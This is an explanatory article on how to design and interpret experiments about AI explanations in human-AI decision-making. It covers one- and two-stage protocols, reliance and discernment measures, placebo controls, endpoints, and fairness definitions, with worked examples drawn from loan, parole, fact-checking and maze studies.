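# Designing experiments on explanations in human-AI decision-making: research questions, reliance and fairness

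## What happens in an experiment on explanations of AI advice?

AI decision support is software that proposes an answer to a case and leaves the final decision to a person. For example, a lender's system might predict that an applicant will not repay a loan, and a loan officer reads the prediction before approving or refusing the application. Similar systems advise people in healthcare, criminal justice and hiring. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that full automation in such fields often raises safety, ethical and legal concerns.

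Many of these systems also display an explanation of why the software recommends what it does. Advocates expect two benefits. A loan officer who can see the grounds for a refusal should notice when they are poor, and so follow good advice and reject bad advice. An officer who can see that the software counts an applicant's gender against her should also be able to correct for it. Researchers test these expectations on people because they are claims about how people behave. Lai and colleagues surveyed more than 100 papers on people deciding with AI help, on tasks ranging from bail decisions to chess, and a large portion of that work concerns explanations.

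### One trial, and the comparison that gives it meaning

In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* ("XAI" is short for explainable AI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people act as loan reviewers. Each trial began with an applicant's profile, which listed eleven features, including income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. The participant marked the applicant as credit worthy or not, rated their own confidence and picked the three features that had mattered most. This first answer is the *initial decision*. The AI's recommendation then appeared, along with an explanation for most participants. The participant could keep the first answer or change it, and the resulting answer was the final decision. After ten such cases, participants filled in questionnaires about the system.

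In a *two-stage protocol*, participants make an initial decision before they see the AI's advice, while in a *one-stage protocol* they see the advice together with the case. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) used one stage: participants saw a borrower's profile and the AI's prediction on the same screen and answered once. One stage is quicker, but it leaves no record of what the person would have decided unaided. Most researchers who study reliance now want that record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 of them collected an initial decision.

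To judge whether these answers are right, the researcher needs *ground truth*, a record of the correct answer that depends on neither the participant nor the AI. For loans, this can be whether the borrower repaid. Goyal and colleagues used the outcomes of past loans on the lending website Prosper.

A single trial shows little about the effect of an explanation, because a participant who refuses a loan after reading one might have refused it anyway. He and colleagues therefore assigned participants at random to five groups of 61 or 62. The control group saw the AI's recommendations with no explanation. The other four groups could also consult a dashboard of explanations, one of two scripted chat assistants, or an assistant that ran on a large language model. (The language-model group was a follow-up that the preregistered plan did not include.) Random assignment should make the groups alike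 on average in skill, caution and familiarity with loans. If their decisions then differ by more than chance would produce, the explanation is the likely cause. If the control group had worked without the AI's advice, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice.

This design is *between-subjects* because each person belongs to only one condition. In a *within-subjects* design, the same person decides under several conditions, and the researcher compares each person's decisions across them. This removes noise from differences between people, but practice and fatigue can affect decisions in later conditions. Researchers usually address this by counterbalancing, which means giving different participants the conditions in different orders. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a counterbalanced lab experiment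 on parole in which participants made decisions with and without the AI's help, and in one condition also saw a chart of the model's bias.

Goyal and colleagues combined both designs. Only some participants saw explanations, and every participant made ten loan decisions before a notice about the model's bias and ten after it. The notice said that the model had approved women at about 65% of the rate for men. The order was fixed because participants could not unlearn the notice. Since every group received it, some of the change between the first ten decisions and the second ten could be due to practice.

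### Kinds of explanation

Most explanations in these experiments belong to one of four kinds.

- **Highlighted features** show how much each part of the case pushed the model towards its recommendation. Two methods dominate. LIME varies the input slightly, fits a simple linear model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of this single case, and reads the importance of each feature off the simple model's weights. SHAP gives each feature its average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features.
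- **Similar examples** are past cases that resemble the present one, shown with their known outcomes: three earlier applicants with much the same income and debts, say, and whether they repaid.
- **Counterfactuals** state a change, usually the smallest one, that would have altered the recommendation. Lai and colleagues give the example of an applicant who would have received the loan with an income $10,000 higher.
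- **Text written by a language model** puts the reasons into sentences. In the experiment by He and colleagues the assistant ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It took the participant's question, chose a suitable method such as SHAP or a counterfactual, and wrote up the result. The prose was thus a layer over the other kinds of explanation. A language model can also write a justification with no such method underneath, and a reader may not be able to tell the difference.

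All four can explain a single recommendation. An explanation can also describe the model as a whole, as the bias chart in the parole experiment did.

### Four things that can happen to a recommendation

A person *adheres* to a recommendation if their final decision matches it and *overrides* it if their final decision differs. The recommendation is either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. The names below follow *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024).

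| | Person adheres | Person overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation correct** | Correct adherence | Detrimental override |
| **Recommendation wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective override |

Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan to an applicant who would have repaid it. If the reviewer follows the recommendation, this is called detrimental adherence; approving the loan instead is called a corrective override.

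When a task has only two possible answers, the final decision is right in exactly two of the four cells. Accuracy is therefore the share of correct adherence plus the share of corrective overrides. (With three or more possible answers the sum can overstate accuracy, since a person can reject a wrong recommendation and land on a different wrong answer.)

Suppose two reviewers each decide the same 20 applications with advice from an AI, which is right about 14 of them. Only one reviewer sees explanations of the advice.

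| | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct adherence | 11 | 13 |
| Detrimental override | 3 | 1 |
| Detrimental adherence | 3 | 5 |
| Corrective override | 3 | 1 |
| **Adherence, all cases** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| **Accuracy** | 14 of 20 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |

The reviewer with explanations accepted two more correct recommendations and two more wrong ones than the reviewer without them, so their accuracy was the same. *Discernment*, the ability to follow correct recommendations more often than wrong ones, was worse with explanations. The reviewer without explanations followed 79% of the correct recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, while the reviewer with explanations followed 93% and 83%. Neither achieved *complementary performance*, which requires the person and AI together to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. The AI alone would have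 scored 70%.

### Trust, reliance and decision quality

*Trust* is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Reliance* is how people act on each recommendation, by following or overriding it. People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it. A reviewer with many applications and little time may follow a system she doubts, while a confident reviewer may overrule one he trusts. Schoeffer and colleagues list time constraints, perceived risk and self-confidence among the other factors that affect reliance.

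In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a questionnaire about trust and belief in the AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire therefore gives some information about reliance, but it is a poor substitute for counting how often participants follow the advice.

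The loan experiment by He and colleagues had a similar result. Final decisions agreed with the AI clearly more often in the language-model group (89%) than in the control group (74%), yet the language-model group did not score significantly higher on any of the three trust scales. This shows that a large change in reliance can occur without a detectable change in trust, although with about 61 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust.

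*Decision quality* is how good the final decisions are, judged against ground truth. The simplest measure is accuracy. When some errors cost more than others, as when a defaulted loan loses a bank more than refusing a good customer does, a payoff that weights errors by their cost is more informative. In the study by He and colleagues, agreement with the AI rose to between 85% and 89% in all four explanation groups. Mean accuracy was 62% in the control group and between 63% and 67% in the others, but these differences were not statistically significant. The AI alone was right in 70% of cases.

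Whether the explanations worked depends on the *endpoint*, the outcome by which a study judges success. They had a strong effect on adherence, but the experiment found no reliable benefit for accuracy.

### Three meanings of fairness

*Distributive fairness* concerns the outcomes of decisions. In these experiments it mostly means how errors are distributed across groups, such as whether reviewers refuse creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. An *error-rate gap* is the difference between two groups in the rate of one kind of error. *Procedural fairness* concerns how someone reaches the decision, including which information counts. A model that lowers an applicant's score because she is a woman raises a procedural objection even if its errors affect women and men equally. *Fairness perceptions* are people's answers when researchers ask how fair the AI or its procedure is.

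Schoeffer and colleagues measured both perceptions and error-rate gaps, and the two sets of results conflicted. Participants read short biographies and decided, with an AI recommendation, whether each person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw explanations that highlighted gendered words, such as pronouns, "husband" and "wife". Another saw explanations that highlighted job-related words, such as "faculty" and "phd". A third saw no explanation. All three groups received the same recommendations.

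Participants who saw the gendered highlights rated the fairness of the AI's procedures 2.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.53 for those who saw job-related highlights. But the gendered group's errors were spread more evenly between women and men. With no explanation, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. This gap was 9.7 points in the gendered group and more than 19.3 points in the job-related group. If the aim was to spread errors evenly, a researcher who collected only fairness ratings would have picked the wrong explanation.

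### Why studies of "reliance" or "fairness" can disagree

Experiments that report on reliance may count different events. Raees and Papangelis found three schemes in use for classifying the same sequence of decisions. If a reviewer is wrong at first, sees a correct recommendation and switches to it, this is "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. If the reviewer is right from the start, receives a correct recommendation and keeps the same answer, the first scheme counts this as appropriate reliance. The second excludes it because such agreement does not show whether the advice had any influence. A study with many easy cases could therefore look excellent under the first scheme but have hardly any usable data under the second.

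The choice of reliance measure can even reverse a conclusion within one dataset. He et al. looked separately at cases where the participant's initial decision was wrong and the AI was right, and at cases where the participant was right and the AI wrong. In the first set, participants switched to the correct answer 35% of the time on average in the control group and 60% with the basic chat assistant. In the second set, participants kept their correct answer 57% of the time in the control group and 23% with the chat assistant. The assistant looks helpful on the first measure and harmful on the second.

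"Fairness" is used at least as broadly. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) sorted 85 user studies of explanations by what they measured, and used "fairness" to mean whether users perceive a model as fair. Schoeffer and colleagues instead compared error rates in the final decisions, and Goyal and colleagues compared approval rates.

Even the last two can differ. For example, ten men and ten women apply for loans, and six in each group would repay. A reviewer approves the six men who would repay and six women, only three of whom would repay. The approval rate is 60% for both groups, but she has refused half of the creditworthy women and none of the creditworthy men.

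## Which research question should a study of explanations ask?

No experiment can answer the question "Do explanations improve trust and fairness?" as it stands. A bank considering adding explanations to its lending software would need to specify whether "trust" includes reliance, and whether "fairness" means loan officers' perceptions or the error rates of their decisions. It would also need to specify what kind of explanation the officers see, and what they would see without it.

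Suppose the bank assigns its officers at random to see each recommendation either alone or with a list of the features that mattered most to the model. The vague question then becomes three testable ones:

1. Do officers who see the list score higher on a trust questionnaire?
2. Do they show better discernment between correct and wrong recommendations?
3. Is the gap between creditworthy women and creditworthy men in the rate of mistaken refusals smaller?

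The answers can differ. For example, the list might raise trust, leave discernment unchanged and widen the gap. How fair the officers believe the software to be is a separate question that needs its own questionnaire. Researchers may ask all of these questions in one study, but before they see any data they should name the endpoint that will decide whether the explanation worked. The more endpoints they measure, the more likely one is to look favourable by chance.

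### The parts of an answerable question

A complete research question specifies the decision-makers, the decision, the explanation, the comparison, the endpoint, and the *mechanism*, which is how the researchers expect the explanation to work, because changing any of these can change the answer. One example is, "When loan officers decide on personal loans with an AI's advice, does seeing a list of the three most influential features make their final decisions more accurate than seeing the recommendation alone, by showing them when the model has relied on an out-of-date record?"

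The choice of participants matters because people interpret an explanation using what they already know. An experienced loan officer may realise that a credit record is out of date, but an online volunteer has only the profile on the screen. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, point out that people can check an AI's answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a correct one.

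The decision participants are asked to make also matters, including the exact options they are given. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. Participants saw its true-or-false verdict and how certain it was as a percentage, and they could open the two documents behind the verdict. In pilot sessions, participants had to say whether each claim was true, and they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers therefore changed the options to "use AI prediction" and "do more research", and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People then paid more attention to the AI, but the new options changed what the experiment could show. Someone who asks for more research on a correct verdict has not misjudged the claim, so the answers measure willingness to use the AI's verdict rather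 than the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

The word "explanation" is too general for a research question. According to *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), most earlier experiments on AI decision support tested explanations based on features. A summary such as "explanations do not improve reliance" is therefore often based on tests of feature lists and highlighted words, and it may not hold for explanations that use similar examples or counterfactuals.

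### What each comparison isolates

Four conditions are enough for most studies: no AI, the AI's recommendation alone, the recommendation with a placebo explanation, and the recommendation with the explanation under test. A *placebo explanation* looks like a real one and takes about as long to read, but contains no information about the case. For a loan application, it could be "The system compared this application with its data on past loans."

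| Condition | Compared with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | No AI | The effect of the advice |
| Placebo explanation | Recommendation alone | The effect of having any explanation on the screen |
| Explanation under test | Placebo explanation | The effect of the explanation's content |
| Explanation under test | Recommendation alone | The effects of presence and content combined |

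The placebo is worth including, since people may trust a system more simply because it appears to give reasons. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which the mere presence of an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless of its quality. A bank that only wants to know whether to switch the explanations on can compare recommendations with and without them, but it needs the placebo to claim that officers use the information in the explanations.

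Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an experiment with three of the four conditions. They asked 102 people to judge from photographs whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate of food. Participants without AI were right 46% of the time, those with recommendations alone 68%, and those with recommendations and explanations 74%. Recommendations therefore raised accuracy by 22 percentage points, and adding explanations raised it by 6 more. Without the recommendation-only group, the researchers might have attributed the whole 28-point gain to the explanations.

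The evidence for the 6 points is weaker than the evidence for the 22. Only 19 people saw recommendations alone, and the significance test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person, which makes a difference look more certain than it is. The researchers report that a near-identical repetition gave the same main results. Without a placebo group, however, the study can't show whether the gain came from the content of the explanations or from their presence.

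Some "no explanation" control groups see something close to a placebo. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, the control group saw a sentence that repeated the AI's verdict and certainty, which were already on the screen. This group reported using the sentence in 34% of their decisions, while the groups with real explanations reported using them in about 60%. Comparing explanations with such a sentence measures a different effect from comparing them with no extra text.

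A confidence score is another alternative to an explanation, and it is easier to produce and quicker to read. Fok and Weld list three tasks on which people with explanations achieved complementary performance, but so did people who saw only recommendations and confidence scores. If the software can already display its confidence, the baseline should include it.

Results can also depend on whether each participant sees one style of explanation or several. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, studied how just people find automated decisions under different styles of explanation. Participants who saw several styles tended to judge decisions less just when the explanation cited a similar past case, but style mostly made no significant difference when each participant saw only one. An applicant normally receives only one explanation, so the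 single-style design is closer to practice.

### Endpoints that match the claim

A study can make the right comparison and still answer the wrong question if its endpoint doesn't measure what the claim is about. Researchers often replace the decision with a *proxy task* that is easier to set up and score. Most often, they ask participants to predict what the AI will decide. They also often use a questionnaire instead of measuring behaviour.

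Buçinca and colleagues tested both substitutes. Besides the 102 people who made their own decisions about fat, they recruited 183 others for a proxy task. These participants learned how much fat each plate contained and predicted the AI's answer. Both experiments used the same two kinds of explanation: four photographs of plates that the AI classed as similar, and a list of the ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds, one in each half of the session.

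| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI's answer** | | |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 58% | 42% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making their own decisions** | | |
| Participants who trusted this version more | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted the similar plates more in the proxy task but trusted the ingredients more when they made their own decisions, even though the ingredients left them worse at catching the AI's mistakes. A designer who relied on trust ratings from real decisions would have picked the version that let more errors through, and scores on the proxy task would have shown no difference between the two.

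Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of thought, because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when they make their own decisions. In a small follow-up that fits this account, eleven people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as most people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them read more closely. The result is only suggestive because the sample was small and mainly graduate students, but it shows how collecting spoken comments and decisions in the same session could affect the findings.

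Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*, kept attitude and behaviour apart from the start, with three hypotheses about each. Their 380 participants set a price for subletting each of six apartments, saw a recommended price, and then settled on a final one. The researchers measured trust with a twelve-item questionnaire and reliance with the *weight of advice*, the fraction of the distance to the recommendation that a person moves:

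weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (recommendation − initial estimate)

Someone who starts at $1,000, sees a recommendation of $830 and settles on $915 has moved $85 out of $170, a weight of 0.5.

Trust scores did not differ significantly between participants who saw important features, counterfactuals or no explanation, and none of the planned comparisons of reliance was significant. After looking at a chart of the results, the researchers split the data by the direction of the advice. When the AI recommended a lower price, participants gave its advice significantly more weight with counterfactuals (0.78 on average) than without an explanation (0.69). When it recommended a higher price, explanations had no effect. The abstract reports that explanations can significantly increase reliance, but a difference found only after such a split is better treated as a hypothesis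 for the next experiment.

Even a solid increase in reliance on the advice would not have shown better decisions. The "AI" picked a random price between 10% and 20% above or below the participant's own, so there was no correct price to judge decisions against. The experiment could only test whether explanations draw people towards advice.

In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust scores correlated with following advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. The paper calls the questionnaire a measure of "subjective trust", but the thesis that reprints it, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls it "subjective reliance". The thesis's term can confuse readers because the scores are answers to survey questions, not a record of whether participants followed the advice.

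The correlation itself is also doubtful. Both versions report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Combining groups can turn negative correlations into a positive one, but only if the groups differ a good deal in both trust and use of the advice. These groups did not differ significantly in either, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right. A scale may have been reversed in one of the analyses. Until someone resolves this, r = 0.425 is weak support for using a trust questionnaire in place of a count of decisions.

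Helpfulness ratings alone don't show whether explanations change how people use an AI's predictions. In the same experiment, participants rated the two real explanations 3.8 and 3.9 for helpfulness on a five-point scale, against 3.3 for the restated verdict. But the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the AI's prediction, whether it was correct or wrong.

### The mechanism is part of the question

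When an explanation has no effect, participants may have ignored it, or they may have read it carefully and found nothing they could use. These problems need different remedies, but measuring only final decisions does not show which one occurred. Researchers who state how they expect an explanation to affect decisions can also predict where an effect should and should not appear.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. In a simplified version where checking always reveals the right answer, let *b* be the value of a correct answer, *q* the probability that the advice is wrong, and *c* the effort of checking, in the same units as *b*. Following the advice without checking is worth (1 − *q*)*b* on average, and checking is worth *b* − *c*,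 so checking is worthwhile only if *c* is less than *qb*.

Say a correct answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, so checking is worthwhile if it takes less than 10 cents of effort. If checking takes 30 cents of effort unaided and 4 cents with an explanation, the explanation gives someone who would have just followed the AI a reason to check. The explanation makes no difference if the task is so easy that checking takes only 3 cents of effort without it, or if reading the explanation itself takes 25 cents of effort.

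The experiments used mazes with four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted route to that exit, which passed through a wall whenever the AI was wrong. In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced how often participants followed wrong recommendations in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), but had no detectable effect in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. The researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too.

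They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions ("left, left, up, right"). Participants followed more wrong recommendations than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In an exploratory experiment, the researchers made the explanation easier to use by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong recommendation. Participants also followed fewer wrong recommendations when bonuses for correct answers were larger, as the account predicts.

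These results are good evidence that the effort of checking matters, but the mazes made explanations unusually useful because every wrong recommendation came with a visibly faulty route. A lending model that wrongly refuses an applicant may still list sensible reasons. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) raises another objection, that research on using explanations to verify advice has looked only at over-reliance and has not compared it with what people decide unaided. A fall in detrimental adherence is no gain if rejections of correct advice rise by as much. Vasconcelos and colleagues partly answer this objection with an exploratory analysis in which explanations raised accuracy in large mazes.

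Fok and Weld argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A maze is laborious to solve, for example, but a route drawn through it is quick to check. Similarly, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source lets the reader confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise in a film review does not let the reader confirm that the review is favourable, because the critic may go on to condemn the film.

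To support this claim, Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from published experiments. The explanation let people verify the answer on 5 of them, and people achieved complementary performance on all 5. Complementary performance was absent on 21 of the other 24, and on the remaining 3, recommendations and confidence scores produced it without explanations. All 29 tasks fit the claim, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification when the results were already public. A stricter test would have judges rate the explanations without knowing the experiments' results.

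Their argument poses a problem for research on loans and parole, because no list of features can verify a prediction about what an applicant will do. Whether an applicant will repay is a fact about the future, and two applicants with identical profiles may behave differently. A study of these decisions therefore needs another mechanism by which explanations could help. Researchers usually propose that the explanation exposes a flaw in the model's reasoning, such as a penalty for being a woman. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen but expect it to help only rarely. The AI's reasons may look credible even when its recommendation is wrong. An officer who does spot a flaw may reject a recommendation that was correct despite it, and still has to work out the answer from scratch.

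A mechanism is worth including in the research question when it leads to a prediction that could fail. Fok and Weld offer one such prediction, which they had not tested, about a task of finding the nearest of three exits from a maze. An explanation that shows a route to the recommended exit proves that the exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. Routes to all three exits would allow a direct comparison, and Fok and Weld predict complementary performance only when all three are shown.

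Researchers can also directly observe how explanations affect the way people make decisions. Warren and colleagues recorded whether participants opened the documents behind each verdict. In the group with no real explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. So the explanations replaced some of the checking, which final decisions alone would not have shown, because the explanations had no significant effect on the use of the AI's predictions.

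### The path from explanations to fair outcomes

Claims about fairness usually depend on a longer chain of steps. For example, an officer reads an explanation, concludes that the software is unfair, overrides it more often, and so treats women and men more equally. In *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022) describe this path from explanation to fairness perceptions to reliance to distributive fairness. They found that earlier experiments had tested only parts of it, and that few had addressed the step from perceptions to reliance. Their later experiment on occupations measured perceptions, reliance and error rates together.

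Each link can fail, including the one from explanations to perceptions. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an outcome was uneven, and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. Perceptions matched the facts in those cases, but explanations can also mislead people. Buçinca and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which participants trusted a biased model almost ten times more when a misleading explanation hid the bias than when a truthful one revealed it.

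The wording of the questionnaire also matters. *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) includes an item that asks whether people received enough information to judge if the procedures are fair. An officer who learns from an explanation that the software penalises women could agree completely with that item and still consider the software unfair. A higher score means people feel better informed, so researchers should not report it as a rise in perceived fairness.

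It is hard to test whether perceptions of fairness affect reliance, because people who think a system unfair differ in other ways from people who think it fair. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, found that participants' existing trust in machine learning significantly affected how they reacted to explanations. Someone who distrusts machine learning may rate a system as unfair and override it often, without either causing the other. Randomly assigning explanations does not remove this problem, because every group will still include such people. Researchers would need to shift perceptions separately, for instance with a notice about the model's bias, but the notice would also tell people in which direction to correct the model.

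How reliance affects outcomes depends on which recommendations people override. Suppose an AI recommends refusing loans to 20 of 100 creditworthy women and 10 of 100 creditworthy men, a gap of 10 percentage points. Loan officers follow every recommendation about the men, but an explanation leads them to override 10 of the 100 recommendations about the women.

| Which 10 recommendations they override | Creditworthy women refused | Gap with men |
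|---|---|---|
| Only mistaken refusals | 10 of 100 | 0 points |
| A random 10 (on average 2 refusals, 8 approvals) | 26 of 100 | 16 points |
| Only correct approvals | 30 of 100 | 20 points |

The number of overrides is the same in every row, but the gap ranges from zero to twice its original size. A study that finds more overrides of an unfair model has therefore not yet shown whether outcomes are fairer.

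In the loan study by Goyal and colleagues, explanations on their own made participants better at recognising that the model was unfair, but the participants' decisions became less equal between women and men. A researcher who wants to claim that explanations make decisions fairer therefore has to measure error rates in the final decisions, and also needs to measure the steps in between to explain the result.

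### Explanations that serve other purposes

Some people want explanations for reasons that have little to do with reliance. Fok and Weld restrict their argument to individual decisions and say that explanations may be better suited to debugging a model, auditing it or discovering new patterns in the data. They also point to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the "right to explanation" for people affected by automated decisions. A study that measures only adherence and overrides would not show whether explanations serve these purposes, but each purpose can have its own endpoint.

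Asking people to predict a model's answers is a reasonable test of whether explanations help them understand the model. The task is a poor proxy for good decisions, but it measures understanding directly. Asking people to rate their own understanding is a weaker substitute. In the experiment on food, participants with explanations agreed more strongly that they understood the AI's recommendations (3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.67), but nobody tested whether they did.

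A study of *learning* should measure how well people perform after the AI is removed. Researchers could train two groups on the same cases, one with explanations and one with recommendations alone, and then compare their unaided decisions on new cases. Explanations might make people better at the task even if they don't improve accuracy during training.

*Contestation* changes the first part of the question, because here the applicant needs the explanation. A refused applicant might use it to find an error in her record, appeal, or work out what to change before applying again. Scharowski and colleagues note that counterfactuals should be especially useful for this. Suitable endpoints would be the share of applicants who find an error that researchers planted in the file, or the share of justified appeals that succeed. An explanation could do well on both without changing any of the loan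 officer's decisions. A bank could have good reason to provide it, but would still have no evidence that its officers decide better or more fairly.

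## What must participants know before their decisions can be called wrong?

If the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain and getting soaked is much worse than carrying an umbrella, taking the umbrella is the best choice, even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, use an umbrella example to separate the quality of a decision from its outcome. They argue that researchers can call participants' decisions biased or flawed only if the participants had enough information to work out the best decision. The test is whether a *rational agent*, an imaginary person who takes in everything on the screen and reasons without error, could have worked it out.

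Many claims about explanations depend on how participants should have decided. For example, "explanations cause over-reliance" means that people followed the AI more than they should have, so the researcher needs to know how much they should have followed it.

### The parts of a decision problem

Hullman and colleagues base their definition on statistical decision theory and information economics. Its parts are easiest to see in an example, such as a participant predicting whether police will rearrest a released defendant.

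- The **uncertain state** is the fact the participant does not know, here re-arrest or no re-arrest.
- The **prior probability**, or base rate, is how common re-arrest is among the defendants in the study.
- The **signals** are everything the participant sees about the case, including the defendant's file, the AI's prediction and any explanation. To use them, the participant must know how they relate to the state, such as how often the AI is right when it predicts re-arrest.
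- The **actions** are the answers the participant may give.
- The **scoring rule** assigns points or money to every combination of answer and state.

A rational agent combines the prior with the signals to get the probability of re-arrest, then chooses the action with the highest expected score. This choice is the *normative decision*. Participants do not need the prior when a signal gives the probability directly. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, for instance, the picture alone determines which exit is correct.

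Once participants have the information they need, a researcher can ask where they lose points. They may start from the wrong base rate, misread the signals, combine the two badly, or reach a sound probability and then choose the wrong action. They may also have misunderstood the instructions, which can look like any of these errors. An explanation that helps people read a signal will not help someone who struggles to choose the right action.

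### A prediction task with too little information

Suppose researchers ask participants, "Will this person be arrested again?" All participants see the AI's prediction, and half also see an explanation. They aren't told how common re-arrest is, how accurate the AI is, or which kind of error is worse. Participants who see explanations follow 70% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 55% for those who don't, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance.

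A participant who assumes that the AI is nearly always right should follow almost every prediction, and one who assumes it is little better than chance should mostly ignore it. A third may think it worse to wrongly predict a re-arrest than to miss one, and so predict re-arrest only when almost certain. All three could be reasoning correctly from different assumptions about how accurate the AI is or which errors are worse.

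| Claim | Original instructions | Complete instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations made participants follow more wrong predictions | Supported | Supported |
| Explanations changed the share of correct answers | Can be tested | Can be tested |
| Participants relied on the AI more than they should have | Blocked | Can be tested |
| Participants neglected the base rate | Blocked | Can be tested if researchers also ask what participants think the base rate is |

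The claims in the top two rows still hold because they only compare groups, and random assignment is enough to show that the explanation caused the difference. The claims in the other two rows compare participants with a standard that nobody gave them.

The researchers could repair the study with instructions like these:

> Each case is a defendant whom a court released. Out of every 100, police arrested 30 again within two years. The software predicted re-arrest for 21 of those 30 and for 14 of the other 70. You start with $5 and lose 20 cents for every wrong answer, whether you predicted re-arrest or not.

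The software predicts re-arrest for 35 defendants in 100 and is right about 21 of them, or 60%. Of the 65 for whom it predicts no re-arrest, police arrest 9, or 14%. If the prediction is the only information about each case, a rational participant should therefore follow every prediction, including the 23 in 100 that turn out to be wrong, because nothing on the screen distinguishes those from the correct ones. By this standard, following 70% of the wrong predictions is not too much reliance.

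Stating only the AI's overall accuracy would not have been enough. Suppose police re-arrest 10 defendants in 100, and the software still identifies 70% of them (7 of 10) and still raises false alarms for 20% of the others (18 of 90). Its accuracy rises from 77% to 79%, but only 7 of its 25 predictions of re-arrest are right. A participant who knows only the accuracy can't tell that most predictions of re-arrest are wrong.

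Most studies also show participants a file with details such as age and past convictions. The totals are then no longer enough, because a rational participant would also need to know how those details relate to re-arrest. Researchers can let participants study past cases with known outcomes, or show a probability for each case that accounts for both the file and the prediction.

The wording of such a probability matters. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which people decide whether to book flights with the help of a model that predicts delays, and see "the model's confidence in its prediction". They object that this figure takes account of the flight's features but not of the prediction itself. That objection is weak for a model that always gives the same answer to the same features, because the features then determine the prediction. They also object that participants cannot know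 what the "confidence" is a probability of, and this holds for any model.

### How many studies give enough information

Hullman and colleagues checked how common the problem is among 46 experiments from the survey by Lai and colleagues, all published between 2018 and 2021. The framework did not apply to 7 of them, which collected only perceptions or matters of taste, such as reactions to music recommendations. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these, 10 (26%) gave participants enough information, 7 in every condition and 3 in only some. Another 25 (64%) did not give enough, and 4 reported too little to tell. Hullman and colleagues write that "at best" over 70% of the studies fell short, but that figure counts the 4 unclear ones as failures.

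The review does not report which part was missing most often, but it describes several recurring faults. Only 7 of the 39 studies judged answers by the same scoring rule they used to pay participants, and 25 used a different one. Even when participants had enough information, it was sometimes false. Most commonly, researchers told participants the model's accuracy on a test set, then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different. Researchers also rarely compared participants' scores with the best achievable score, and often wrote as if 100% accuracy were possible.

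These figures are a reasonable guide to older practice. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so most studies were assessed by only one person, and deciding what counts as "enough" information involves some discretion. Studies published since 2021 may also do better.

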